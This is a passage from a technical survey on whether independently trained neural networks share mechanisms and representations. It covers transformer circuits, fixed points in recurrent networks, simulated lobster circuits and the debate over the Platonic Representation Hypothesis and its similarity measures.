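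Another difficulty is that the critical head in the two larger Qwen2.5 models is in the first layer, for both indirect objects and factual recall. In Xu's controls, disabling five random heads in OLMo's first layer lowered accuracy on a sequence-continuation task by an average of 57.5 points, because that layer does basic processing of the input. Venkatesh's controls disabled heads in other layers, so they do not rule out this kind of general damage. The Qwen2.5 models may have a bottleneck that every task passes through, rather than a one-head circuit for each task.

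Whether a model appears to have a circuit can depend on how strongly the test cues it. Venkatesh's 160-million-parameter Pythia model also did worse than chance on repeated tokens, which would suggest that it has no working induction circuit, but that test repeated only one token before the model had to predict the next. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) repeated five tokens in a row, and a Pythia model of the same size gave the right continuation at least 92.9% of the time.

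### Agreement on content but not on location

*What, Where, and How* compares two models trained on code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. It covers 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as loops and imports. For each concept, it uses one set of 50 prompts that contain the concept and a second set of 50 in which the same keyword appears without its usual meaning, for instance inside a comment. A neuron counts as specific to the concept if it is active for all the prompts in the first set but not for all those in the second.

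The two models had fairly similar rankings of concepts by their share of such neurons. The rank correlation was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, the share was highest around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. This difference remains relative to each model's depth, since Qwen has 28 layers and DeepSeek has 32. For a group of Python keywords including "import" and "break", Qwen's circuits were already large in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's were almost empty until layers 10 to 12.

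The paper concludes that universality holds for what a model represents but not for how it organises its computation. The evidence for the first claim is weak. According to the paper, the share of concept-specific neurons depends largely on the keyword's ambiguity, which is a property of the programming language. Two models could produce the same ranking because they were given the same keywords, even if they processed them quite differently. Repeating the measurement on untrained models, as in the tests of fitted algorithms, would help show how much of the agreement comes from learning.

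The study also disabled the neurons to test whether they matter, but only for Python in Qwen. The effect was clear and specific for four of the seven reported concepts and marginal for two. For the seventh, "break", disabling the neurons had less effect than disabling random ones. The study covers only two models, so it can't show which of their many differences made one process concepts early and the other late.

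### One model can have several mechanisms for a task

Comparisons like these assume that each model has one circuit per task. Two 2026 studies tested this assumption by changing the inputs to a single model, and their conclusions at first appear opposite.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They scored each circuit by how much of the model's performance it preserves, where 1 means all of it and 0 means no more than with everything disabled. They first deliberately mixed addition with entity binding, a task in which the model reads where several objects are and then has to name the object in a particular box. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model used different mechanisms for the two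 tasks. Yet a search on a mixture of the two produced a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, which shows that a circuit can score well without being a single mechanism.

They then wrote different versions of the same task, for example with three people instead of two, or with a passive sentence instead of an active one. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on the others:

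| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on questions about the first object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for what people consider one task. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Every circuit transferred in only one task, continuing a repeated sequence, which induction heads perform.

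Bayat Makou and colleagues also studied how models copy sequences, but varied only how common the words were. They divided words into four groups by frequency in Pythia's training data and added a mixed control group. They then searched for a circuit three times for each group in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits for different groups of words shared, on average, only 37% of their combined connections. Repeating the search for the same group gave circuits that shared only 39%, so nearly all of the variation came from the search itself. Connections that seemed specific to one group also improved performance on the others, by 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. The researchers concluded that the many circuits were versions of one mechanism.

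As a control, they trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue, and first confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the models. Their method detected the difference in those six, so it can find separate mechanisms when they exist. With real word frequencies, it could still have missed effects smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. It also could not detect differences inside a component or between positions in the text.

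The result depends heavily on how strictly we define "shared". In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the connections found for all five groups recovered only about 14% of the circuit's accuracy, while those found for most groups recovered at least 99%. If a shared mechanism had to appear in every circuit, the model would seem to have hardly any.

The two studies are compatible. Changing word frequency does not change the problem, while adding a person or asking about a later object may require extra computation. In both studies, circuits for copying transferred well. Many of the other failures Rai and colleagues found were in one direction only, which makes them hard to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their largest model, where circuits for rare words scored 92% on common words but circuits for common words scored only 72% on rare ones. They attribute this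 to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That explanation does not apply to Rai and colleagues' results, because they compared circuits of equal size, but a one-way failure need not mean that there are two algorithms.

Both results make it harder to compare models. If two searches in one model find circuits that share only 39% of their connections, low overlap between circuits is no evidence of different mechanisms. If a model has several mechanisms for indirect objects, two models may appear to differ because a particular set of sentences activates different ones in each. Within one model, researchers can settle such questions by running one circuit on the other's inputs. They cannot simply move a circuit from Pythia to OLMo, because Pythia's heads have no fixed counterparts in OLMo, so they have to rely on descriptions of what the heads do.

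### Which similarities survive

Across Pythia models of different sizes, circuits remained largely similar in function, in the relations between their steps and in timing, at least for simple tasks. Their position and number of components varied. Because these models share their data and general design, comparing them isolates the effect of size unusually well, but it cannot show what would happen in another family.

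The similarity that holds up best across model families is that models contain attention heads with the same function. Induction heads are the clearest example, and S-inhibition heads are a plausible one. The models may still use these heads in different algorithms, since families differed in which heads a task depended on most, which layers were involved, and how easily removing a few heads could break the circuit. Timing may also be similar across families, but the evidence is limited to rough agreement between a few developers' models.

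The small samples weaken the positive results more than the negative ones. Even if researchers had picked three families at random and found perfect agreement, there could still be many exceptions. But a single sound counterexample refutes a claim about all models, so if the measurements are reliable, Xu's three models can count heavily against the idea that every model relies mainly on the same type of head to identify indirect objects. The claim about induction heads could be refuted in the same way, either by a capable transformer with several layers and no induction heads or by one that copied sequences just as well after researchers disabled all its induction heads.

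## Recurrent networks trained on the same task

Researchers can compare only a few independently trained language models because each one is expensive to train. Small recurrent networks need so little compute that researchers can train thousands of them, and neuroscientists have done so because they use these networks as models of brain circuits. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time. Its internal state is a list of numbers, one for each neuron, and at each step the network calculates a new state from the old one and the latest input.

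### How a network remembers a bit

Suppose a network receives occasional pulses of 1 or −1 and has to report the most recent one. A single neuron can do this:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + 3x_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the state at step $t$, $x_t$ is the pulse (or 0 if there is none), and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without a pulse, the network has three fixed points, or states that stay the same from one step to the next, at 0.958, 0 and −0.958. The fixed points at 0.958 and −0.958 are stable and can each hold a memory, because if a little noise moves the state away from one of them, only about a sixth of the error is left one step later. The fixed point at 0 is unstable, since small deviations from it roughly double at each step, and it marks the boundary between the two memories. A pulse of −1 takes the state from 0.958 to −0.795, and the state then settles at −0.958 over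 the next few steps.

With hundreds of neurons, researchers have to search for fixed points numerically. A survey, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), describes the usual method, which David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced. It holds the input constant and looks for states that minimise

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2,$$

where $F$ is the network's update rule. This quantity measures how far the state moves in one step. It is zero at a fixed point and very small at a slow point, which can also hold a memory for the length of a trial. The researchers then check in which directions small deviations shrink or grow. At a saddle point, they shrink in some directions and grow in others.

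### Different geometry, similar fixed points

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method on three tasks. In the flip-flop task, a network remembers three bits, each set by its own stream of pulses. In the second task, it produces a sine wave whose frequency depends on a constant input. In the third, context-dependent integration, it keeps a running total of whichever of two noisy streams a cue selects.

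The group combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 configurations with 30 seeds, for 2,880 networks per task. One architecture was the plain recurrent network, and the other three added gates, components that learn how much of the old state to keep.

They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by measuring how well a linear transformation could align the states of two networks. On all three tasks, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function. The activation function could matter more than training. On the integration task, a trained network could resemble an untrained one more closely than it resembled a trained network with a different activation function.

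The fixed points varied far less. Flip-flop networks typically had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits, arranged like the corners of a cube. Saddle points between the corners directed the state from one memory to another. To compare these arrangements, the group started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where the state ended up. The resulting probabilities were very similar across architectures. In the sine-wave task, networks had one fixed point for each frequency, in the middle of the loop the state travels around.

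The networks agreed less closely on integration. They kept the running total along a line of approximate fixed points, whose arrangement differed somewhat by activation function. Plain networks used a single direction in state space to add up the input, while gated networks used many. Maheswaranathan and colleagues consider these essentially the same strategy, which is reasonable at their level of description but would be wrong at a finer one.

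Their method could compare two networks only if they had the same number of fixed points, so the group discarded every network whose number differed from the most common one. This matters for a claim of universality because the comparison could not detect one of the clearest ways in which two arrangements can differ. Over 90% of the networks had the same number, which is a substantial finding by itself. But the discarded networks may not have been spread evenly across the 96 configurations. They could include every network in nine of them, which would suggest that some settings lead to a different solution.

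The group also tuned the learning rate separately for each configuration and did not test how changing it affected the solution. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports that, on a simple memory task, the learning rate helped determine whether networks relied on slow points or on a limit cycle, a closed loop that the network's state follows repeatedly. Adding a short period after the response could also change the mechanism.

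### Inputs outside the training range

In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak started with a network of two neurons and four weights. Its state begins at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) ten time units later. They trained 10,000 of these networks from random starting weights and found qualitatively different solutions. In one, the state settles at a stable fixed point near the target. In another, it follows a limit cycle that passes near the target, and in a third, it reaches the target at the right moment and then decays to zero. The task constrains the state at only one time after the start, so it does not distinguish between these solutions.

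They then trained 400 plain networks on each of three larger tasks. They describe the hyperparameters as identical, although the networks came in four sizes, from 20 to 50 neurons. In one task, the network receives a "ready" pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a "set" pulse. It must then wait for the same interval before responding.

One network followed separate paths through its state space during the two intervals, while another used a single path for both. In the second network, the "ready" pulse put the state on a path that led to the response, and the "set" pulse shifted the state to a different point on that path so that the response came at the right time. Both networks were accurate on the trained intervals. But the second network's path led to the response even without a "set" pulse, so when Turner and colleagues delayed that pulse beyond the trained range, the network responded too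 early. The first network stayed on a limit cycle until the pulse arrived.

Another task was to compare the strengths of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks stored the strength of the first pulse at slow points and others in limit cycles. This difference showed in the outputs only when the researchers used stronger pulses and longer delays, which made the outputs of a limit-cycle network oscillate.

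Turner and colleagues sorted the solutions by simulating each network for a long time and condensing its behaviour into a small graph of which states lead to which. Four graphs covered 93% of the 400 networks that reproduced intervals, so the networks differed in a limited number of ways. However, the most common graph for one type of gated network did not occur in any of the 400 plain networks, so training plain networks with more seeds would have been a poor way to find it.

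These results conflict less with those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues than they seem to. Turner and colleagues also tested context-dependent integration and found only differences of degree. They suggest that tasks such as the flip-flop, which require the right output at every step, constrain the solution more than tasks that require one answer at the end. This is only a conjecture, but it fits the two-neuron example well. Three tasks are a very small sample, and if the conjecture is right, the choice of tasks affects how much agreement researchers find.

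Other tasks have also produced a mixture of solutions. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) describes four mechanisms for one working-memory task, which noise disrupted in different ways. If each memory had its own fixed point, noise could push the state towards the wrong one. If all memories led to a single fixed point along different slow paths, noise could push the state off the correct path. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms. In every run, the slowest rhythm had its own population of neurons, but the way networks switched between a given pair of rhythms varied. A network could activate different neurons, shift its average level of activity, or change the relative timing of its neurons so that some rhythms cancelled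 out.

### Measuring behaviour, dynamics and weights separately

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied what leads networks trained on the same task to similar solutions. They trained 3,400 plain recurrent networks on four tasks: flip-flop, sine wave generation, comparing two pulses, and tracking position from speed and direction. For each condition, they trained 50 networks to a similar error and measured at three levels their degeneracy, which occurs when structurally different systems produce the same behaviour.

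For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial (or of the delay between pulses) and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next state from recent ones. If $A_x$ and $A_y$ are the rules for two networks, the distance between them is

$$\min_{C}\,\lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert,$$

where $C$ can be any rotation or reflection. For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' tables of recurrent weights after reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible.

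The table shows how much the networks differed from one another when the researchers changed each factor. Feature learning is how much a network changes its internal features during training, rather than relying on the random ones it started with.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less varied | More varied | Less varied |
| Stronger feature learning | Less varied | More varied | More varied |
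| Larger network | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |

Training on harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar but their weights less similar. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because harder tasks require the weights to change more from their random starting values.

Feature learning made networks' dynamics more alike on ordinary trials but their behaviour less alike on longer ones, possibly because the networks had fitted the training trials too closely. Similar dynamics during training therefore do not guarantee similar responses to new inputs, so tests like Turner and colleagues' are worth running even when networks appear alike.

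Larger networks were more alike when the researchers held the strength of feature learning constant. Under standard training, though, wider networks tend to rely more on their random starting features, which can make their dynamics more varied. Whether networks become more alike as they grow may therefore depend on how the other settings change with size.

These measurements are averages, so they do not show how many mechanisms there are. Suppose 50 networks fall into two groups of 25, with a distance of 0 within each group and 1 between the groups. The average distance between pairs is 0.51, the same as if every pair were 0.51 apart. The first case would suggest two distinct solutions, and the second a continuous spread.

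### Why ordinary training may hide alternatives

Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers looking for shared mechanisms to use larger networks, regularisation or harder tasks. Doing so makes a common solution easier to find, but it also means choosing conditions under which networks are likely to reach the same one. Ordinary training may have a similar effect without anyone intending it. According to *KPFlow* (2025), researchers have repeatedly seen recurrent networks trained by gradient descent undergo "dynamic collapse", in which they end up with simple solutions built from fixed points and a few other standard parts.

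Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, show how this can happen on a very simple task. A linear network receives a pulse of some size and has to output the same number after a delay $\tau$. If $W$ holds the recurrent weights, $b$ the input weights and $c$ the output weights, the network succeeds whenever

$$c^\top e^{(W - I)\tau}\, b = 1,$$

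where $I$ is the identity matrix. A huge variety of weights satisfy this equation. With the smallest possible weights, the network keeps the number in one direction of its state space, where it fades very slowly or not at all if the delay is long. With the least possible activity, it does something quite different. A near-optimal design passes the signal along a chain of neurons that amplify it at each step, so that the activity is high only around the time the answer is due.

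Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a solution close to the one with the smallest weights. Qian and Pehlevan trained nonlinear networks with penalties on both weights and activity. When the penalty on weights became small enough relative to the penalty on activity, the stable fixed points disappeared. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' 96 configurations varied the strength of a weight penalty but did not replace it with a penalty on activity, so they were unlikely to reveal solutions without stable fixed points.

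An earlier paper describes a way to look for alternatives deliberately. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, first train a network in the usual way. They then train a second network on the same task with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\, S(R_2, R_1).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary error on the task, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the activities of the two networks, and $S$ is the share of the first network's activity that a linear function of the second's can predict. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The calculation leaves out the part of the activity that produces the output, because two networks with the same outputs have to match in that part. A third network receives a penalty for predicting the activity of either of the first two, and so on.

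Qian and Pehlevan's penalty measures how well the second network predicts the first. If the second network kept a copy of the old solution in a small part of its activity, that copy would predict the old solution perfectly and the network would receive the full penalty. If the penalty instead measured how well the first network predicts the second, the second could keep the copy and fill the rest of its activity with irrelevant signals. Its penalty would then be low even though its mechanism had not changed.

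The comparison group had 40 ordinary networks per task, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. On the flip-flop task, the ordinary networks formed the familiar cube, with a stable fixed point at each of its eight corners, one per output state. The first alternative network had no stable fixed point at any of these states, and its activity oscillated. The second had fixed points at all eight corners, but they were unstable. In context-dependent integration, oscillations replaced the ordinary networks' lines of fixed points. In a task that required remembering an angle, ordinary networks stored it on a ring of fixed points, whereas in an alternative network the whole pattern rotated while the angles stayed in order.

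The alternatives' flip-flop outputs had small but noticeable errors, and ordinary networks usually did better under the conditions they had trained on. Some alternatives did better under harder conditions. One remembered angles more accurately when noise was high and the delay was long, but less accurately when the delay was short.

The alternative flip-flop networks show that a network can remember three bits fairly well without stable fixed points, although they arguably did not solve the task if solving it requires near-perfect performance. The study has only two alternatives for each task, so it cannot show how many other solutions exist or how common they are.

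*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) starts from five trained flip-flop networks and changes their weights gradually while keeping the error below 0.01. When the researchers steered these changes towards greater differences, they reached networks that were further apart in activity and dynamics than independently trained ones, even though the weights had moved less. This suggests that networks trained from different seeds can underrepresent the range of networks that work, though a greater distance need not mean a different mechanism.

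### Twenty million model circuits

One way to avoid the biases of training is to simulate many combinations of parameters instead. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied the pyloric rhythm, a pattern that a small group of nerve cells in the lobster's stomach produces by firing in a fixed order. Their model had three neurons and seven connections, or synapses. They chose five versions of each of two neurons, six versions of the third, and five or six strengths for each synapse, then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

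In 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. In 452,516, or 2.2%, the rhythm also fell within the range of 99 real lobster preparations on all 15 features measured. These circuits included all 150 possible combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters, and exceeded 3 nanosiemens (on a scale up to 100) in only 0.1% of the successful circuits.

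This kind of search covers circuits that fail as well as those that work, so it can provide evidence about what a rhythm requires. In this model, the rhythm nearly always needs one synapse to be weak, but it doesn't need any particular strength for the other six. The percentages depend on which values the researchers tested, and they had picked versions of the neurons that already behaved realistically.

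The search does not show how much real lobsters differ from one another. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether databases of simulated circuits are suited to answering this question. If evolution or development favours certain combinations, living lobsters could have only a small share of the combinations that work, and the same may be true of trained networks.

The counts describe differences in parameters, which correspond most closely to Huang and colleagues' measurements of weights, so they don't mean that there are 452,516 mechanisms. All the successful circuits contain the same three types of neuron firing in the same order, and the speed of the rhythm depends largely on the same pacemaker. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar pattern in small recurrent networks that an evolutionary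 search had optimised to produce the rhythm. In one set, every network's neurons started and stopped firing in the same order, yet seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their permitted range.

### What training produces and what a task requires

The claim that training a network on the flip-flop task produces eight stable fixed points is easy to confuse with the claim that the task itself, remembering three bits, requires them, because the same experiments seem to support both.

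Robustness across hyperparameters can support the claim about training. That claim concerns a population of training runs, which researchers can sample by varying the seed, size, architecture and other settings. It can hold despite some exceptions if researchers report how common they are, but it applies only within the range of settings they varied.

The claim about the task covers every network that could do it, including those that ordinary training would never find. Trained networks are a biased sample of that population, and a larger sample from the same procedure has the same bias. Supporting the claim requires a proof, an exhaustive search of a defined set of circuits, or at least a serious attempt to find a counterexample. One good counterexample refutes it, but not the claim about training. For example, Qian and Pehlevan's ordinary networks formed the cube, and their alternatives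 do not change that. Similarly, a few ReLU neurons can do modular addition without sinusoids, but nearly every trained network that researchers examined used them.

In their introduction, Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe universal properties as "determined primarily by the task" and expect to find them in brain circuits that solve the same task. Their experiments give good evidence about training on three tasks. Extending this to brains requires assuming either that the task has no real alternative solution or that brains tend toward much the same solutions as gradient descent.

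Qian and Pehlevan (2026) tested the second assumption. They trained networks to reproduce a one-dimensional summary of activity in the motor cortex of mice, recorded while the animals remembered a cue. They then tested how well the networks predicted activity after the signal to respond, a period they had mostly left out of the training. Networks with a strong preference for small weights predicted it poorly because their output levelled off instead of decaying. Networks with a strong preference for low activity also did poorly because their output decayed too fast. Networks between these extremes predicted it best. When trained with noise, they also reproduced a puzzling feature of the recordings, in which patterns that account for little of the activity have a large effect on the animal's choice. The evidence comes from only one brain area and one task, but in that case the usual preference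 for small weights led to the wrong dynamics.

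## Representational similarity between models of growing size

Among small recurrent networks, the geometry of the activity depended heavily on the architecture. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that this dependence weakens as models grow. They propose that networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data converge on a shared representation as they grow and improve, and that this representation is a statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the models supposedly recover the things that cast them.

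Here, a representation is a function that turns each input into a vector, such as the activations in one layer. Vectors from different models often have different lengths, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each model maps to similar vectors, rather than comparing the vectors directly across models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks. Models that did well on more of the tasks also represented a set of 1,000 photographs more similarly to one another. The sample had 17 transformers and 61 ResNets, an older design, and many of the ResNets were trained on synthetic images. If most of the strongest models were transformers, their shared architecture could explain some of the similarity.

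A harder test compared vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its similarities between captions matched the vision models' similarities between images. More detailed captions also improved the match. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between that and a perfect match is noise or a real difference.

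"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that few representations can serve many tasks at once, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one. It also proves that certain learners converge in an idealised world where every kind of data carries exactly the same information. Real captions leave out much of what is in a picture, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

### All pairs or only neighbours

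Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure, which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Subtract each model's average vector from its other vectors, and let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product of the vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$ in one model and $L_{ij}$ the same quantity in the other. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

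Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. For each input, it is the fraction of the $k$ closest inputs in one model that are also among the $k$ closest in the other.

CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap can give very different scores. Suppose each model represents an input by a single number. CKA is then the squared correlation between the two models' numbers. One model puts a cat, a dog, a car, a lorry, an apple and a pear at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21. Another puts the car and lorry at 0 and 1 and the cat and dog at 10 and 11, and keeps the apple and pear at 20 and 21. Each input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap for $k = 1$ is 1, but CKA is only about 0.25.

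Conversely, two models can have high CKA but no nearest neighbours in common. For example, one model puts a cat, a lion, a dog and a wolf at 0, 1, 3 and 4, and a car, a lorry, a dinghy and a ferry at 100, 101, 103 and 104. Another model swaps the lion with the dog and the lorry with the dinghy. No item keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 0, but CKA is above 0.99 because both models keep the animals far from the vehicles.

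Huh and colleagues based their main results on how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours two models share. They had started with CKA and found only "a very weak trend of alignment between models". They argue that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That is reasonable, but they chose the nearest-neighbour measure after CKA gave weak results, which makes the trend less convincing.

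### Why larger models score higher by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that greater model width and depth can each raise similarity scores even when the representations being compared are unrelated.

For a fixed number of inputs, the CKA score between unrelated models rises with width. Suppose two unrelated models represent each of 1,000 inputs by 100 random numbers. Each coordinate in one model will have a small accidental correlation with each coordinate in the other. CKA sums the squares of these correlations, so positive and negative ones do not cancel. The squares average 1/999 over 10,000 pairs of coordinates, so they total about 10. CKA then divides this total by roughly 100, which gives 0.1. With 400 dimensions, the total is about 160 and the divisor about 400, so the score rises to 0.4. In general, the chance score is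 about $d/n$ for $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs. This is a leading-order estimate. A more exact calculation gives 0.09 and 0.29, which is still a large increase.

Measured CKA can overstate similarity even when the models are partly similar. If half the variance in each representation comes from a signal that both models share, the true CKA is 0.25, but with a fixed number of inputs, the measured value approaches 1 as the models get wider.

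Two unrelated layers have an expected neighbour overlap of $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, whatever their width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is just under 0.01, or about 0.1 shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues' highest score of 0.16 means that the models shared 1.6 of every ten neighbours on average.

Deeper models can get higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so they usually compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. The best of 100 independent chance scores is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so the effect is smaller in real models but still present. When Gröger and colleagues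 built "models" of up to 128 layers from random numbers, the highest CKA rose with the number of layers.

### What remains after shuffling

Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that the images have the wrong ones, then measure the similarity again. The same shuffle applies to every layer, and the researchers again take the highest score over all pairs of layers. They repeat this several hundred times and set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If $s$ is the original score, the corrected score is

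$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\right).$$

Suppose two small models have a similarity score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and two large models have a score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. The raw score rises with size, but the corrected score falls from 0.22 to 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions as Huh and colleagues. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models. The Gaussian version of CKA uses a similarity that decreases with distance. Procrustes similarity measures how well one set of vectors fits the other after a rotation. It takes a lot of computation, so the Procrustes result covers only 48 pairs.

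| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, Gaussian version | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CKA, unbiased version | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both global and local measures, but the growth of global similarity with capability mostly disappeared. A correlation of 0.45 remained, but the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, all from 2022 and 2023, and a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance among 12 models. The result therefore removes the evidence for a global trend but does not rule one out. Comparisons of video models with language models showed the same pattern.

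Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim, since models with the same global geometry would also have the same neighbours. Most of Huh and colleagues' evidence still supports it, because they relied mainly on neighbour overlap.

The Aristotelian hypothesis covers which inputs are close together but not how close they are. To test agreement on local distances, Gröger and colleagues used the Gaussian version of CKA with a very narrow bandwidth, so that only very close inputs counted as similar. The raw scores were near 1, but most were no higher than those obtained after shuffling. However, with a bandwidth of 0.1, two inputs half a unit apart have a similarity of about 0.000004, so nearly every input counts as similar only to itself. Any two models would then look almost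 identical with or without shuffling, so the test could miss real agreement on distances.

### Relations and distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues object that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and then counted the links that two models' trees shared.

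On the same 204 pairs, with the same correction, tree overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. The two measures ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge on global relations as well as local ones.

They also tested distances more directly, by giving a shared link less weight the more its relative length differed between the two models. At the loosest setting, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.91, and neighbour overlap kept 86% of its original value. At a setting ten times stricter, the same difference reduces the weight to 0.39, and the overlap kept 39%. Another tenfold tightening left 6%. Stricter settings necessarily lower the score, but the score's increase with model size also flattened out, which is more informative. The retained percentages suggest that the models' distances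 typically differ by only 10% or 15%. But distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway, so this need not mean much agreement.

The tree measure is less global than it seems because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle*. In the vision and language models they examined, these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. There were more of the remaining shared links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increased with model size. Most of the apparently global convergence may therefore repeat the local result.

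Shi and colleagues also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend. Chance scores differ between layers because they depend on how many directions a layer effectively uses. Suppose the middle layers of two models score 0.50, with a chance level of 0.10, and the last layers score 0.45, with a chance level of 0.40. The correction adjusts the middle layers' score using the last layers' chance level, which gives about 0.17. Using the middle layers' own chance level would give 0.44. In the LLaMA family, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, correcting CKA did not change the direction of its trend.

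This objection is strong for ordinary CKA, but it does not obviously explain the result for unbiased CKA. Shi and colleagues' own calculation gives the unbiased version a chance score of zero at every layer, with little variation, so the correction should have barely changed it. But in Gröger and colleagues' experiments, its trend fell from 0.65 to nothing. Until someone explains this, it is unclear whether global similarity grows with scale.

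Neighbour overlap also depends on how it is measured. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overlap collapses on much larger sets of images and captions if the number of neighbours stays the same. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly constant. Claims that models share neighbourhoods therefore need to specify the neighbourhood size.

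### When two representations count as the same

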